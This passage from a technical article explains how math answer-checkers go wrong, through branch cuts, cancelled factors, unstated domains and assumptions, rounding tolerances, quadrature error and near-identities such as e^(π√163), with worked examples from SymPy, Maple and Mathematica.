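We can repair F by adding 2π/√3 each time x passes an odd multiple of π. *An unwinding number pair for continuous expressions of integrals* (2021) generalises this repair. Its method finds the points where the path of integration meets a cut and uses an extended unwinding number to correct the jumps there.

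### Systems that disagree about arccot

The inverse cotangent, arccot, has two common definitions. Maple uses π/2 − arctan x, and Mathematica uses arctan(1/x). They agree for positive x but differ by π for negative x. For example, arccot(−½) is about 2.034 in Maple and −1.107 in Mathematica. A grader that evaluates answers in Mathematica can therefore reject a correct answer if the reference answer came from Maple. Differentiation doesn't show which definition an author meant, because both have the derivative −1/(1 + x²).

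In 2000, *"According to Abramowitz and Stegun" or arccoth needn't be uncouth*, by Corless, Jeffrey and colleagues, compared the values several systems gave for arccot(−1). Maple and Axiom returned 3π/4, while Mathematica and Reduce returned −π/4. Matlab returned −π/4 in floating-point arithmetic and 3π/4 in its symbolic toolbox, so a symbolic check and a numerical check in the same product could have contradicted each other. The standard handbook by Abramowitz and Stegun also gave different values in its first and ninth printings.

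In *Couth and uncouth function pairs*, Cook (2026) uses "uncouth" for pairs whose inverse functions don't match. The cosine and hyperbolic cosine, for example, satisfy cos z = cosh(iz), but with the usual branch cuts the corresponding identity for their inverses, arccosh z = i arccos z, is true above the real axis and false below it. Cook checked the pairs in the Python library NumPy, adding definitions for the missing functions, and found that the cosine and secant pairs are uncouth and the others are couth, provided that arccot z means arctan(1/z).

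#### Kahan's rules

In 1987, Kahan argued that the cuts of the standard inverse functions follow from a few rules. Chyzak and colleagues restate them:

- A cut must not cross the part of the real line where the function is already smooth.
- Reflecting the cuts in the real axis must leave them unchanged.
- If the function is odd, meaning that f(−z) = −f(z), turning the cuts through half a circle about zero must also leave them unchanged.
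- Cuts begin and end at singularities, the points where the function stops being analytic.
- Cuts might as well be straight.

The arctangent has singularities at i and −i. A straight branch cut between them could pass through 0, or it could go up from i and down from −i and meet at infinity. A cut through 0 would cross the real line, where the arctangent is smooth, so the cut must go through infinity.

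For arccot, the rules give different answers because people start with different functions on the real line, and the rules don't determine which function is right. One version, π/2 − arctan x, is smooth at 0 and has the same cuts as the arctangent. Another, arctan(1/x), jumps from −π/2 to π/2 at 0, so its cut can run straight from −i to i.

### Values on the cut itself

Kahan's rules specify where a cut lies but not which value the function takes on it. The choice of value affects equations such as log(1/z) = −log z, which is true everywhere except on the negative real axis. At z = −1, the left side is πi and the right side is −πi.

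If an equation fails only on the negative real axis, a checker that uses random complex points will accept it, because such points have probability zero of landing on that axis. Testing negative real points reveals the error. For the equation √(z − 1)√(z + 1) = √(z² − 1), complex points in all directions reveal the error, while real points from −1 to 1 do not. A checker that uses only one kind of point will therefore miss some errors.

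Whether accepting log(1/z) = −log z is a mistake depends on what z represents. Bradford and Davenport suggest that a system could accept such an equation with a warning, or when the user has asked it to ignore exceptional sets with no area. This is reasonable if z is a general complex number, but a bad policy if z stands for a negative real quantity, since the equation then fails for every relevant value.

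Standard floating-point arithmetic has both +0 and −0, and Kahan proposed using the sign of zero to record which side of the cut a number is on. A program can then treat −1 + 0i as just above the cut, with logarithm πi, and −1 − 0i as just below it, with logarithm −πi. The reciprocal of −1 + 0i is −1 − 0i, so log(1/z) = −log z also holds on the cut.

Corless and colleagues find the idea of using signed zeros attractive, but point out that it doesn't determine what a computer algebra system should return for log(−1), because an exact −1 has no signed zero attached. Signed zeros also don't fix equations that fail away from the cut, such as log(zw) = log z + log w.

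Rounding can also move a number across a cut. In exact arithmetic, log(e^(−πi)) = log(−1) = πi. But in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, e^(−πi) is about −1 − 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶i, which is just below the cut, so the computed logarithm is about −πi. A numerical check would reject the true equation log(e^(−πi)) = πi because the two sides differ by about 2πi, far beyond any sensible tolerance.

### Computing the cuts of a whole formula

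A checker could choose better points if it had the locations of the cuts. Handbooks list them for log z or arcsin z, but a formula usually applies these functions to more complicated expressions. *Branch Cuts in Computer Algebra* (Dingle and Fateman, 1994) gives a procedure for finding the cuts of some composed functions. England and colleagues built a more extensive version into Maple 17.

To find the cuts of log(z² − 1), for example, their program looks for the values of z that make z² − 1 a negative real number. With z = x + iy, the real part of z² − 1 is x² − y² − 1 and the imaginary part is 2xy, which is zero when x or y is zero. If y = 0, the real part is negative for x between −1 and 1, and if x = 0, it is always negative. The cuts are therefore the real segment from −1 to 1 and the whole imaginary axis.

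They can also be curves. England, Cheb-Terrab and colleagues (2013), in *Branch Cuts in Maple 17*, give the example

2 arcsin z = arcsin(2z√(1 − z²)).

The right side has cuts along the two branches of the hyperbola x² − y² = ½. The equation is true in the hourglass-shaped region between them and false outside it. On the real line, it is true from −0.707 to 0.707 and false beyond. At z = 0.9, for example, the left side is about 2.24 and the right side about 0.90. A check at ten random real numbers between −1 and 1 would miss the failure about 3% of the time.

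Maple 17 finds both branch cuts of log(−√z), but Maple 16 reported only the one on the positive real axis, where −√z is negative, and missed the one on the negative real axis, which comes from the square root.

The newer program can also report cuts where the expression doesn't jump. For log(z + 1) − log(z − 1), it combines the cuts of the two logarithms and returns the whole real axis below 1. The only real cut is from −1 to 1, because below −1 both logarithms jump by the same amount and the jumps cancel. England and colleagues call the part below −1 a spurious cut, and Maple 17 keeps such cuts because removing them could risk losing a true one. This is the right choice for checking identities, since a missing cut can lead to a false acceptance, while an unnecessary one only adds test points.

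### Testing one point in each region

Once we know the cuts, a few well-chosen numerical tests can prove an identity. Bradford and Davenport published a method for this in 2002. It first confirms that the two sides are values of the same many-valued function. For square roots, it checks that the squares of the two sides are equal. The method then finds all the cuts, divides the plane into regions along them, and tests one point in each region.

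One point is enough because neither side jumps inside a region. If the two sides can differ only in sign and they agree at one point where they aren't zero, they agree throughout the region, by the identity theorem for analytic functions. Showing first that they can differ only in sign is essential, since x² and x³ agree at x = 1 but not nearby. It also means that the calculation doesn't need much accuracy, as long as the system can bound its error well enough to tell the possible values apart.

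For √(1 − z)√(1 + z) = √(1 − z²), the cuts are the real numbers above 1 and those below −1. These two half-lines and the rest of the plane make three regions. Bradford and Davenport test the points 2, −2 and 0. Both sides are i√3 at 2 and −2, and 1 at 0. The equation therefore holds on all three regions. (At 1 and −1, where the cuts end, both sides are zero.)

The cuts of √(z − 1)√(z + 1) = √(z² − 1) are the imaginary axis and all the real numbers below 1. They divide the rest of the plane into three regions: the right half, the upper left quarter and the lower left quarter. The equation holds at 2 but fails at −1 + i and −1 − i, so testing one point in each region shows that the equation is not true everywhere, and that it holds only in the right-hand region of the three. Testing a point on each piece of the cuts shows where it holds on the cuts themselves. For example, it holds at −½ but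 fails at −i.

The method works for real variables as well. The formula

arctan x + arctan y = arctan((x + y)/(1 − xy))

is true when xy is less than 1. As xy passes 1, the fraction on the right goes to infinity and returns with the opposite sign. The curve xy = 1 divides the plane into three regions, which we can test at (0, 0), (2, 2) and (−2, −2). The two sides agree at (0, 0), but at (2, 2) they are about 2.214 and −0.927, which differ by π, and at (−2, −2) they differ by −π. A checker that drew x and y between −1 and 1 would never have found this.

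Davenport, Bradford and colleagues (2012), in *Program Verification in the presence of complex numbers, functions with branch cuts etc*, point out that the DLMF gives this formula with a different meaning. There, the arctangent stands for all its possible values, and the formula means that both sides have the same set of values, which is true even at (2, 2). If a program translates the formula into principal values and then rejects it, the mistake is in the translation rather than in the DLMF.

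#### Why the method is hard to automate

Dividing the plane by hand is easy in these examples. Software usually does it by cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which splits space into cells so that each polynomial in a given list is positive, negative or zero throughout each cell. This method often produces many more cells than necessary. For √(1 − z)√(1 + z) = √(1 − z²), Bradford and Davenport needed three regions, but the standard decomposition has 15 cells. It extends the cuts into full lines because the algorithm can't directly use the fact that they are half-lines. For Kahan's teardrop, Maple 16 produced 409 cells, although Davenport and colleagues thought 13 or 19 might be enough.

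A computer can easily check a few hundred test points, but the number grows extremely fast with the number of variables. In the worst case, the growth is doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Each complex variable counts as two real ones, so an identity in z and w requires decomposing four-dimensional space. Phisanbut and colleagues reduced the number of cells by rewriting the polynomials first. For √(z − 1)√(z + 1) = √(z² − 1), this reduced Maple's total from 29 cells to 21.

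Bradford and Davenport's version also covers only some formulas. It allows square roots inside other functions, but no other nesting, and it doesn't allow inverse functions in denominators. Without the limit on nesting, there may be infinitely many cuts, as there are for log(sin z). The possible values of an expression can also lie so close together that no fixed accuracy can distinguish them. For example, the values of sin((arctan 1 + nπ)²) for different whole numbers n come arbitrarily close to 0.

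Even for one complex variable, the method was not fully automatic in 2012. Davenport and colleagues listed Kahan's example as a challenge because no program could yet find a failing point by working through the regions. They also gave a simplification that equals Kahan's left side everywhere, but Maple 16 returned true when they tested whether the two expressions could differ.

Most of these difficulties disappear when a formula has one real variable, because the cuts meet the real line at separate points and the regions are the intervals between them. For the arcsine formula, the dividing points between −1 and 1 are about −0.707 and 0.707, so testing one point in each interval, such as −0.9, 0 and 0.9, is enough to find both failures.

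## How do unstated domains and assumptions make a check mislead?

An equation can fail for reasons other than branch cuts. One side may divide by zero at a single point, or a formula may fail at one value of a parameter. People often leave these restrictions unstated, and computer algebra systems often drop them, so a check can pass a claim that is true for only some of the values it is supposed to cover.

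### Cancelled factors

SymPy turns x/x into 1 as soon as a user types it, before any command to simplify. It stores a/b as a times b⁻¹ and always adds the exponents of equal bases, so the x disappears. The result is right except at x = 0, where x/x has no value.

The simplify command cancels larger factors too. In *Rational function factor cancellation in simplify*, a thread on SymPy's mailing list, EKW (2017) asked why the command turned (x² + x)/((x − 1)(x + 1)) into x/(x − 1). At x = −1, the first expression is 0/0 and the second is ½. SymPy developer Aaron Meurer replied that most users would find the system annoying without this cancellation, partly because calculations often create such undefined points by accident when they multiply and divide by the same term.

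Any checker that tests whether a difference simplifies to zero behaves this way. The grader for *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), a benchmark of university competition problems, marks an answer correct exactly when its difference from the reference simplifies to zero, so it would treat EKW's two expressions as the same answer.

Once SymPy has simplified an expression, it can't reliably find where the original was undefined. Saraogi (2016) describes running into this problem while writing SymPy functions to find domains, in *Automatic simplification leads to wrong results in domain determination*. SymPy automatically simplifies (x − 1)²/(x − 1) to x − 1, but leaves (x² − 2x + 1)/(x − 1) unchanged. The two fractions are equal and both are undefined at x = 1, but a later search can find that gap only in the second. To find such gaps, a checker has to look for zero denominators before SymPy evaluates the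 formula.

### Special values of a parameter

The integral of xⁿ is xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), except when n = −1, where it is ln x. Corless, Jeffrey and Stoutemyer (2020), in *Integrals of functions containing parameters*, call the first formula generic, because it is right for almost all values of n. A comprehensive result would list the exception too.

Computer algebra systems usually return only the generic formula, without its conditions, because covering every special case can quickly make a result unmanageable. For the integral of (a^(pz) − a^(qz))² with respect to z, Maple and Mathematica return a single formula that fails if a is 0 or 1, if p or q is 0, or if p = −q. Mathematica's Solve command also discards solutions that exist only for special parameter values, according to Wolfram's *Manipulating Equations and Inequalities*. For the integral of xⁿ, SageMath instead displays the question "Is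 n equal to -1?" and requires the user to supply an assumption before it gives an answer, as SageMath's *Symbolic Integration* shows.

Suppose a model writes that xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1) is an antiderivative of xⁿ for every n. A computer algebra system differentiates the formula to get (n + 1)xⁿ/(n + 1), then cancels n + 1 to get xⁿ, so the check passes. But the cancellation assumes that n ≠ −1. At n = −1 the formula divides by zero, so the claim is false.

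Sometimes the exceptional value is the most important one. If a weight on a spring has natural frequency k and a force pushes it with frequency ω, its position x satisfies x″ + k²x = cos ωt. Corless and colleagues report that Mathematica and Maple give a solution containing cos(ωt)/(k² − ω²), without warning that it fails when ω = k. When the two frequencies match, the solution contains t sin(kt)/(2k) instead, so the swings keep growing. This is resonance, which engineers design structures to avoid. Substituting the generic solution into the equation doesn't reveal the problem, because the computer algebra system cancels k² − ω² just as it cancelled n + 1.

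Corless and colleagues describe a partial remedy that goes back to Kahan, which is to choose the constant of integration so that the generic formula approaches the special case. For xⁿ, this gives (xⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(n + 1). At x = 2 and n = −0.999, this is about 0.6934, close to ln 2 ≈ 0.6931, whereas the textbook formula gives about 1,000.7. A checker can then test the special case by taking a limit. The same idea works for the spring, where (cos ωt − cos kt)/(k² − ω²) approaches t sin(kt)/(2k) as ω approaches k.

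### What the checker assumes about the variables

A developer can tell SymPy that a symbol stands for a positive number or an integer. This allows more simplification but changes the claim the check tests. The table shows results from SymPy's *Assumptions*, a guide written for version 1.7, and SymPy's *Best Practices*.

| Expression | Result without assumptions | Result with an assumption | Where that result fails |
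|---|---|---|---|
| √(x²) | √(x²) | x, if x is positive | x = −2, where the root is 2 |
| sin(πn) | sin(πn) | 0, if n is an integer | n = ½, where the sine is 1 |
| Integral of e^(−ax) from 0 to infinity | 1/a, on the condition that a has a positive real part | 1/a, if a is positive | a = −1, where the integral is infinite |

If a problem allows x to be any real number but the checker declares x positive, the false claim √(x²) = x passes. It also passes a numerical check that samples only positive values of x. Similarly, the false claim that sin(πn) = 0 for all real n passes if it is tested only at n = 1, 2 and 3.

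Developers have good reasons to add assumptions. Isaac Physics wrongly rejected a version of F/m because SymPy didn't assume that masses and forces were positive. SymPy's documentation recommends declaring whatever is known about a symbol, and the posify command makes every symbol in an expression positive unless that contradicts an existing assumption. But using the same assumptions for every problem is risky, because a physics problem about masses and an algebra problem about real numbers need different ones.

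Some domains are awkward to declare. In *Simplification of a^x * (1/a)^x*, Pierre H (2024) wanted to tell SymPy that b was greater than −1, but SymPy has no assumption for this. The developer Oscar Benjamin suggested replacing b with p − 1 and declaring p positive. A checker would have to find a similar substitution for each variable restricted in this way.

Assumptions can also cause a purely technical error. SymPy treats two symbols with the same name but different assumptions as different variables, and when it parses text, it creates symbols without assumptions unless the developer supplies them. If a checker declares x positive in the reference answer but parses the model's answer as plain text, the difference x − x doesn't cancel, and the checker rejects an identical answer.

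The same mismatch can make SymPy return 0 for a derivative that isn't 0. In an example from its documentation, a user declares z positive and then differentiates the text "z**2" with respect to z. The command returns 0 because SymPy treats the z in the text as a separate variable. A checker with this bug would accept a model's wrong claim that the derivative of z² is 0.

### Conditions attached to a result

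By default, Mathematica gives 1/(1 − x) for the infinite sum 1 + x + x² + … without stating that the sum converges only when |x| < 1. At x = 2, the formula gives −1, but the sum is infinite. Wolfram's *When do I use GenerateConditions and Assumptions with Integrate or Sum?* shows that turning on the GenerateConditions option changes the result to ConditionalExpression[1/(1 − x), Abs[x] < 1], which includes the condition. Under the option's "Automatic" setting, Mathematica leaves out conditions that hold generically, according to Wolfram's *GenerateConditions* (1996).

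Conditions carry over into later calculations. If a checker subtracts 1/(1 − x) from the conditional result, it gets 0 with the condition |x| < 1. A grader that accepts only a plain 0 would reject this, so a developer may strip the condition and keep the 0. Greiner-Petter and colleagues counted such results as successes in their test of the DLMF.

Removing the conditions from a result can hide a contradiction. When Mathematica combines two conditional expressions, the result holds only if both conditions do, according to Wolfram's *ConditionalExpression*. If the reference is x² for positive x and a model answers x² for negative x, the difference is 0 under a condition that no number satisfies. A grader that keeps only the 0 would mark the answer correct.

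An unstated assumption can also make a correct answer fail. For the integral of 1/(x + a) from x = 0 to 1, Mathematica gives log(1 + a) − log a, with a condition that excludes real values of a from −1 to 0. If the user specifies that a is positive, it gives log(1 + 1/a). The two formulas agree wherever the integral exists. At a = −½, the integral doesn't exist, and the first formula gives −πi while the second gives πi. A grader that compared the formulas at that value, without the condition, would reject a correct answer.

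For some problems, the answer depends on the condition. The Mellin transform turns a function f(x) into a function of s by integrating xˢ⁻¹f(x) from 0 to infinity. SymPy's *Integrals* gives three functions whose transform is 1/(s² − 1). The integral converges when s is below −1 for the first function, between −1 and 1 for the second, and above 1 for the third. At x = 2, the functions equal 0.75, −0.25 and 0. A grader that compares only the formula 1/(s² − 1) can't distinguish them.

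SymPy's transform commands sometimes return convergence conditions and sometimes omit them. The Fourier transform command omits them by default. The inverse Mellin transform command treats x as positive, regardless of what the user has declared about it.

### What random points miss

Random sampling is a poor way to find isolated exceptions, since a random real number will almost never be exactly −1. Testing points close to −1 doesn't help either, because (x² − 1)/(x + 1) and x − 1 both equal −1.999 at x = −0.999.

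A checker that samples whole numbers hits exceptional values more often. If it draws both frequencies in the spring problem from 1 to 10, they match in a tenth of the draws. The generic solution then divides by zero, but many checkers skip points where an expression has no value, so they would discard the draws that reveal the exception.

A wrong domain in the answer is harder to detect. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* gives an example from probability in which the reference and the model's answer are both e^(−u/2)/(2π(1 + v²)), for u > 0 and any real v. A SymPy-based checker rejected the model's answer. The paper attributes this to the way the terms are written, but a parsing failure is more likely, as with −4in, perhaps caused by the conditions after the formula.

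A developer could solve that parsing problem by deleting the conditions, but then a model that wrote u > 1 instead of u > 0 would also pass. Its formula agrees with the reference at every point where u > 1, so testing more of those points would not reveal the error. The answer is still wrong, because the probabilities add up to about 0.61 instead of 1. With no restriction on u, they would add up to infinity.

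To catch the narrow domain, the checker has to keep both conditions, draw points from the reference's domain, such as u = ½, and count it as an error if the answer has no value there. To catch a domain that is too wide, it also needs points outside the reference's domain. If the conditions are simple inequalities, comparing them directly is easier and doesn't depend on which points are drawn.

### One name for two functions

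Two systems can use the same name for different functions. The complete elliptic integral K is a common example. Maple and the DLMF write it as a function of the modulus k, while SymPy and Mathematica use the parameter m = k². K(0.5) is therefore about 1.686 in Maple and 1.854 in SymPy. The two conventions agree at 0, so a test there wouldn't reveal a mix-up.

The function appears in the formula for a pendulum's period, 4√(L/g) K(k), where L is the pendulum's length, g is the acceleration due to gravity and k is the sine of half the largest angle of swing. For a pendulum that swings out to 90 degrees, the period is 18% longer than for tiny swings. If someone copies the formula into SymPy without squaring k, the period comes out 33% longer instead of 18%.

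A checker that ignores the difference between k and m can reject a correct answer or pass a wrong one. Suppose the reference uses k, the sine, and a model's answer correctly uses m, the square of the sine. If the checker translates both formulas as if they used the same convention, it will reject the answer. If the model's answer is labeled as using m but leaves the sine unsquared, its formula looks the same as the reference, and the wrong answer passes.

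Definitions of the Fourier transform differ in their constant factors. SymPy's command integrates f(x)e^(−2πixk), so the transform of e^(−x²) is √π e^(−π²k²). Mathematica's default leaves the 2π out of the exponent and divides the integral by √(2π), which gives e^(−k²/4)/√2. At k = 1, the first is about 0.00009 and the second about 0.55. Both are right under their own definitions, and which one the answer should use depends on the question.

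A check can also mislead when it ignores units. The *Putnam-AXIOM* grader deletes words such as "degrees" before comparing answers. If the reference is 60 degrees and a model gives the same angle as π/3 radians, the grader compares π/3 with 60 and rejects the correct answer.

### When an unstated domain is acceptable

Mathematicians leave domains unstated too, and few would object to a textbook that simplifies (x² − 1)/(x + 1) to x − 1. Richard Fateman, a computer algebra researcher, defended SymPy on these grounds in the thread that EKW started. SymPy and its competitors calculate with fractions of polynomials as algebraic objects in which x is a symbol that does not yet stand for a number, so the cancellation is valid.

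In Saraogi's thread, Fateman also argued that a function's domain is part of its definition and can't be worked out from its formula. Sine, for example, might be defined for real numbers, for complex numbers or only from 0 to 2π. This argument defends SymPy well but graders less well, because if the domain is part of the function, a grader that compares only formulas has checked only part of the answer.

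*AgentMath* (2025), a paper on training models to use mathematical tools, has a more useful grading rule. It accepts equivalent forms of an expression unless a change to the domain affects the conclusion, for instance by introducing division by zero. A computer algebra system can't apply this rule to two formulas alone, because whether the change affects the conclusion depends on the question.

A grader can accept x − 1 if the question says to simplify (x² − 1)/(x + 1), but if it asks where the fraction is continuous, the answer must exclude x = −1. Similarly, xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1) is fine for a routine exercise on integrating powers, but not for integrating a series term by term when the series contains x⁻¹. Formulas that fail over a whole region need more care. For example, a grader can accept 1/(1 − x) for the infinite sum 1 + x + x² + ⋯ without a condition if the question already restricts x to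 values between −1 and 1, but not if finding where the sum converges is part of the problem.

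## How do rounding and tolerances make a check mislead?

A numerical check needs a tolerance for small differences, because two correct calculations of the same number often round differently. A loose tolerance lets through wrong answers with small errors, while a tight one can reject a correct formula because of rounding. No single tolerance suits every problem, and the two sides of some false equations agree to so many digits that ordinary floating-point arithmetic can't detect the error at any tolerance.

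### Absolute, relative and mixed tolerances

An absolute tolerance is a fixed limit on the difference between an answer and the reference, whatever the size of the answer. A relative tolerance sets that limit as a fraction of the reference answer. A mixed tolerance combines the two limits, usually by adding them. The table shows how far an answer can be from the reference under an absolute tolerance of 0.001, a relative tolerance of one part in 10,000, and their sum.

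| Reference answer | Absolute | Relative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.000000015 | 0.001 | 0.0000000000015 | Just over 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 1.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 100 | 100.001 |

Absolute tolerances are too loose for small answers. The second row is roughly erfc(4). The complementary error function, erfc(x), is 2/√π times the integral of e^(−t²) from x to infinity, and it shrinks very quickly as x grows. Someone who forgot the 2 would get about 0.8 × 10⁻⁸ instead of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. An absolute tolerance of 0.001, which Greiner-Petter and colleagues used for the DLMF, would accept that answer, or even 0. The same tolerance would catch the mistake at x = 2, where the function is about 0.0047 and halving it changes the value by 0.0023.

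A relative tolerance catches the missing 2 at every x, but it doesn't work when the reference answer is zero. Floating-point arithmetic gives sin π as about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ because the stored value of π is rounded, so a purely relative check would reject the true equation sin π = 0.

Relative tolerances are also too loose for large whole numbers. Xin took 1,287 whole-number answers, changed each by 1 to make it wrong, and ran the four checkers on them. Three rejected every wrong answer. The fourth, the SymPy cascade, has a relative tolerance of one part in 10,000. It rejected all 1,081 wrong answers whose reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more.

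The cascade's overall false acceptance rate of 16.0% mainly reflects how many large answers the test contained. The rate for this kind of error would be zero in a competition whose answers never exceed 999, and could be close to 100% in a set of counting problems with large answers.

Off-by-one errors are common in counting. A set of 13 elements has 8,191 non-empty subsets. A model that included the empty set would answer 8,192, and the cascade would reject that answer. With 14 elements the right answer is 16,383, but the cascade would accept 16,384. Comparing counts exactly would avoid this.

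A mixed tolerance can have both faults. By default, NumPy's comparison function isclose adds an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁸ to a relative one of 10⁻⁵. It accepts 100,001 as equal to 100,000, and half of erfc(4) as equal to erfc(4), which is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸.

### When subtraction destroys the answer

When a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers, their shared digits cancel, and rounding errors may make up much of what remains. For example, the identity

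(1 − cos x)/x² = 2 sin²(x/2)/x²

is true for every x except 0, and both sides approach ½ as x approaches 0. At x = 10⁻⁸, cos x is about 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Double precision, the usual 16-digit floating-point format, rounds this to 1, so the left side becomes exactly 0. The right side needs no subtraction and gives 0.5.

| x | Left side as computed | Right side as computed |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.4999999970 | 0.4999999996 |
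| 10⁻⁶ | 0.5000444503 | 0.5000000000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.4996003611 | 0.5000000000 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0.5000000000 |

A checker that tested x = 10⁻⁸ would reject this true identity at any sensible tolerance. The same rounding can make a false claim pass. Suppose a model outputs the claim that (1 − cos x)/x² approaches 0 as x approaches 0, and a checker tests it by substituting 10⁻⁸. The computed value is exactly 0, so the claim passes at any tolerance. Substituting 10⁻⁴, which is further from 0, would expose the mistake.

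### Errors from numerical integration

To check an integral numerically, a program usually evaluates the function at a limited number of points and combines the values. The error from this method, called quadrature, can be much larger than the rounding error.

The integral of √x from 0 to 1 is exactly 2/3. The trapezoidal rule joins points on the curve with straight lines and adds the areas under them. With 100 strips it gives 0.66646, so a checker with a tolerance of one in a million would reject the correct answer. With 10,000 strips the error falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁷ and the answer passes. More digits would not have helped, because the error comes from replacing the curve with straight lines.

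Numerical integration can also make a wrong answer pass. The integral of sin²(100πx) from 0 to 1 is ½, but the function is zero at every multiple of 1/100. The trapezoidal rule with 100 strips samples only those points, so it gives 0, apart from rounding, and a wrong answer of 0 would pass. Many integration routines compare estimates from different sets of points, which makes this coincidence less likely.

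The tolerance has to allow for both quadrature error and rounding error. If a routine is accurate to only eight digits, a check with a tolerance of 10⁻¹² will reject correct formulas.

### False equations that agree to many digits

*Strange Series and High Precision Fraud* (Borwein and Borwein, 1992) lists twelve equations about infinite sums and invites readers to pick out the true ones. Five are exact, and the other seven are false even though their two sides agree to at least 30 digits, and in one case to more than 42 billion. MathWorld's *High-Precision Fraud* uses that name for any false identity that a limited-precision calculation appears to confirm.

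One of the seven uses tanh π, which is about 0.99627:

⌊tanh π⌋/10 + ⌊2 tanh π⌋/10² + ⌊3 tanh π⌋/10³ + … = 1/81.

The brackets mean rounding down. At first, n tanh π is slightly less than n, so rounding it down gives n − 1. If this continued forever, the sum would be exactly 1/81. But the gap between n and n tanh π grows by about 0.0037 at each step and passes 1 at n = 269. *Close but no cigar* (2021) explains that the 269th numerator is therefore 267 instead of 268. This makes the sum less than 1/81 by about 10⁻²⁶⁹.

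The 42-billion-digit example adds e^(−n²/10¹⁰) over all integers n and divides by 10⁵, which gives almost exactly √π. Bradshaw and Vignat (2023) explain in *Dubious Identities* that this calculation approximates the area under the curve e^(−x²), which is √π, using strips 0.00001 wide.

Quadrature is so accurate for this curve that much wider strips are enough to mislead an ordinary program. With strips of width ½, the false equation becomes

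½ × (the sum of e^(−n²/4) over all whole numbers n) = √π.

The left side is too large by only 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Double-precision numbers near √π are about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so no double-precision comparison can reliably separate the two sides. The calculation needs only 25 terms.

For other false equations, whether the check passes depends on the tolerance. In one of Bradshaw and Vignat's own examples, the sum of n²e^(−n²/2) over all integers supposedly equals the sum of e^(−n²/2). The sums are about 2.5066278 and 2.5066283, so the equation passes at a tolerance of one in a million but fails at one in a billion. Another of their examples contains a variable, λ, but testing more values of it doesn't help because the error is at most about 10⁻¹³⁶⁴⁴⁰ for every λ above ½.

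#### The Borwein integrals

In 2001, David and Jonathan Borwein found a family of integrals whose pattern ends abruptly, according to *An approach to Borwein integrals* (2024). Let sinc x = (sin x)/x. The integral of sinc x from 0 to infinity is π/2. It stays π/2 when sinc x is multiplied by sinc(x/3), then also by sinc(x/5), and so on up to sinc(x/13). Multiplying by sinc(x/15) as well makes the integral slightly smaller than π/2.

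*Properties of associated Legendre conical functions* (2025) describes the Borweins' explanation, which uses Fourier transforms. A simple equivalent uses probability. If you pick one number at random between −1/3 and 1/3, another between −1/5 and 1/5, and so on, the integral is π/2 times the probability that their sum is between −1 and 1.

Up to 1/13, the largest possible sum is about 0.955, so the probability is exactly 1. With 1/15 the largest sum is about 1.0218, and the total can go beyond 1 or −1 if nearly all the numbers are close to their limits. The probability of this is

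t = (0.0218004)⁷ × (3 × 5 × 7 × 9 × 11 × 13 × 15)/(2⁶ × 7!) ≈ 1.47 × 10⁻¹¹.

*Sinc integrals and tiny numbers* (2015) gives the integral as (π/2)(1 − t), which is about 2.31 × 10⁻¹¹ less than π/2. Double precision can represent this difference, but a checker will miss it if its tolerance or quadrature error is larger. Testing the first seven integrals won't reveal the problem either, because they equal π/2 exactly.

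#### Almost a whole number

The number e^(π√163) is about 7.5 × 10⁻¹³ less than the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744. The mailing-list post *e^(pi rt 163)* gives the series s + C₀ − C₁/s + C₂/s² − … for e^(π√163), where s = 640,320³, C₀ = 744 and C₁ = 196,884. The whole number is s + C₀, so the gap is about C₁/s.

Double precision cannot distinguish this whole number from its neighbours, let alone detect the missing 7.5 × 10⁻¹³, because numbers of this size are 32 apart in that format and rounding the exponent can shift the result by hundreds. Even a result correct to 29 digits rounds to the whole number. At 30 digits, twelve nines appear after the decimal point.

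| False claim | Relative difference | Can double precision show it? |
|---|---|---|
| The sums of n²e^(−n²/2) and e^(−n²/2) are equal | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Yes |
| The sinc integral up to x/15 is π/2 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | Yes, with accurate quadrature |
| Half the sum of e^(−n²/4) is √π | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | No |
| e^(π√163) is a whole number | 3 × 10⁻³⁰ | No |
| The tanh π sum is 1/81 | 9 × 10⁻²⁶⁸ | No |

A model's ordinary mistakes rarely produce near-identities, because a wrong sign or a missing factor usually changes an answer by far more than one part in a billion. The risk is greater when someone searches for a formula that matches a known decimal, because the search selects close matches whether or not they are exact.

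### Recomputing with more digits

A checker can often resolve a doubtful case by repeating the calculation at higher precision. As the program uses more digits, the difference between the two sides should keep shrinking if they are equal and settle at a fixed nonzero value if they are not. The table shows the size of the computed difference for the true cosine identity at x = 10⁻⁸ and for the false equation with strips of width ½.

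| Digits used | True cosine identity | False equation for √π |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5 | 0, or rounding error near 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 30 | Below 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.54 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 50 | Below 10⁻³⁴ | 2.54 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

At 16 digits, a checker would probably get both wrong. The results at 30 and 50 digits point to the right verdicts.

Adding digits works only if the program starts from exact inputs. If it has already rounded 0.1 to double precision, more digits won't remove the error, and the checker will report that the stored value and an exact 1/10 are unequal. More digits won't remove quadrature errors either, which remain until the program uses more points or a better rule.

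Even a difference that keeps shrinking doesn't prove equality. Baillie (2011), in *Fun With Very Large Numbers*, discusses an equation between a sum and an integral:

½ + (the sum of f(n) for n = 1, 2, 3, …) = the integral of f(x) from 0 to infinity,

where f(x) is the product sinc(x) sinc(x/3) … sinc(x/(2N + 1)). The equation holds as long as 1 + 1/3 + … + 1/(2N + 1) is no more than 2π, which is true for every N up to 40,248. At N = 40,249 the sides differ by about 8.4 × 10⁻²²⁶⁵⁷⁷, so a checker would need more than 226,000 digits to detect the failure.

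If the denominators are the prime numbers instead of the odd numbers, the equation first fails at around N = 10¹⁷⁶. The difference there is less than 1 divided by 10 to the power 10¹⁶⁵, and no computer could store the digits needed to detect it. Baillie can still prove that the equation fails by adding up the reciprocals of the primes, without evaluating the two sides.

### Choosing a tolerance

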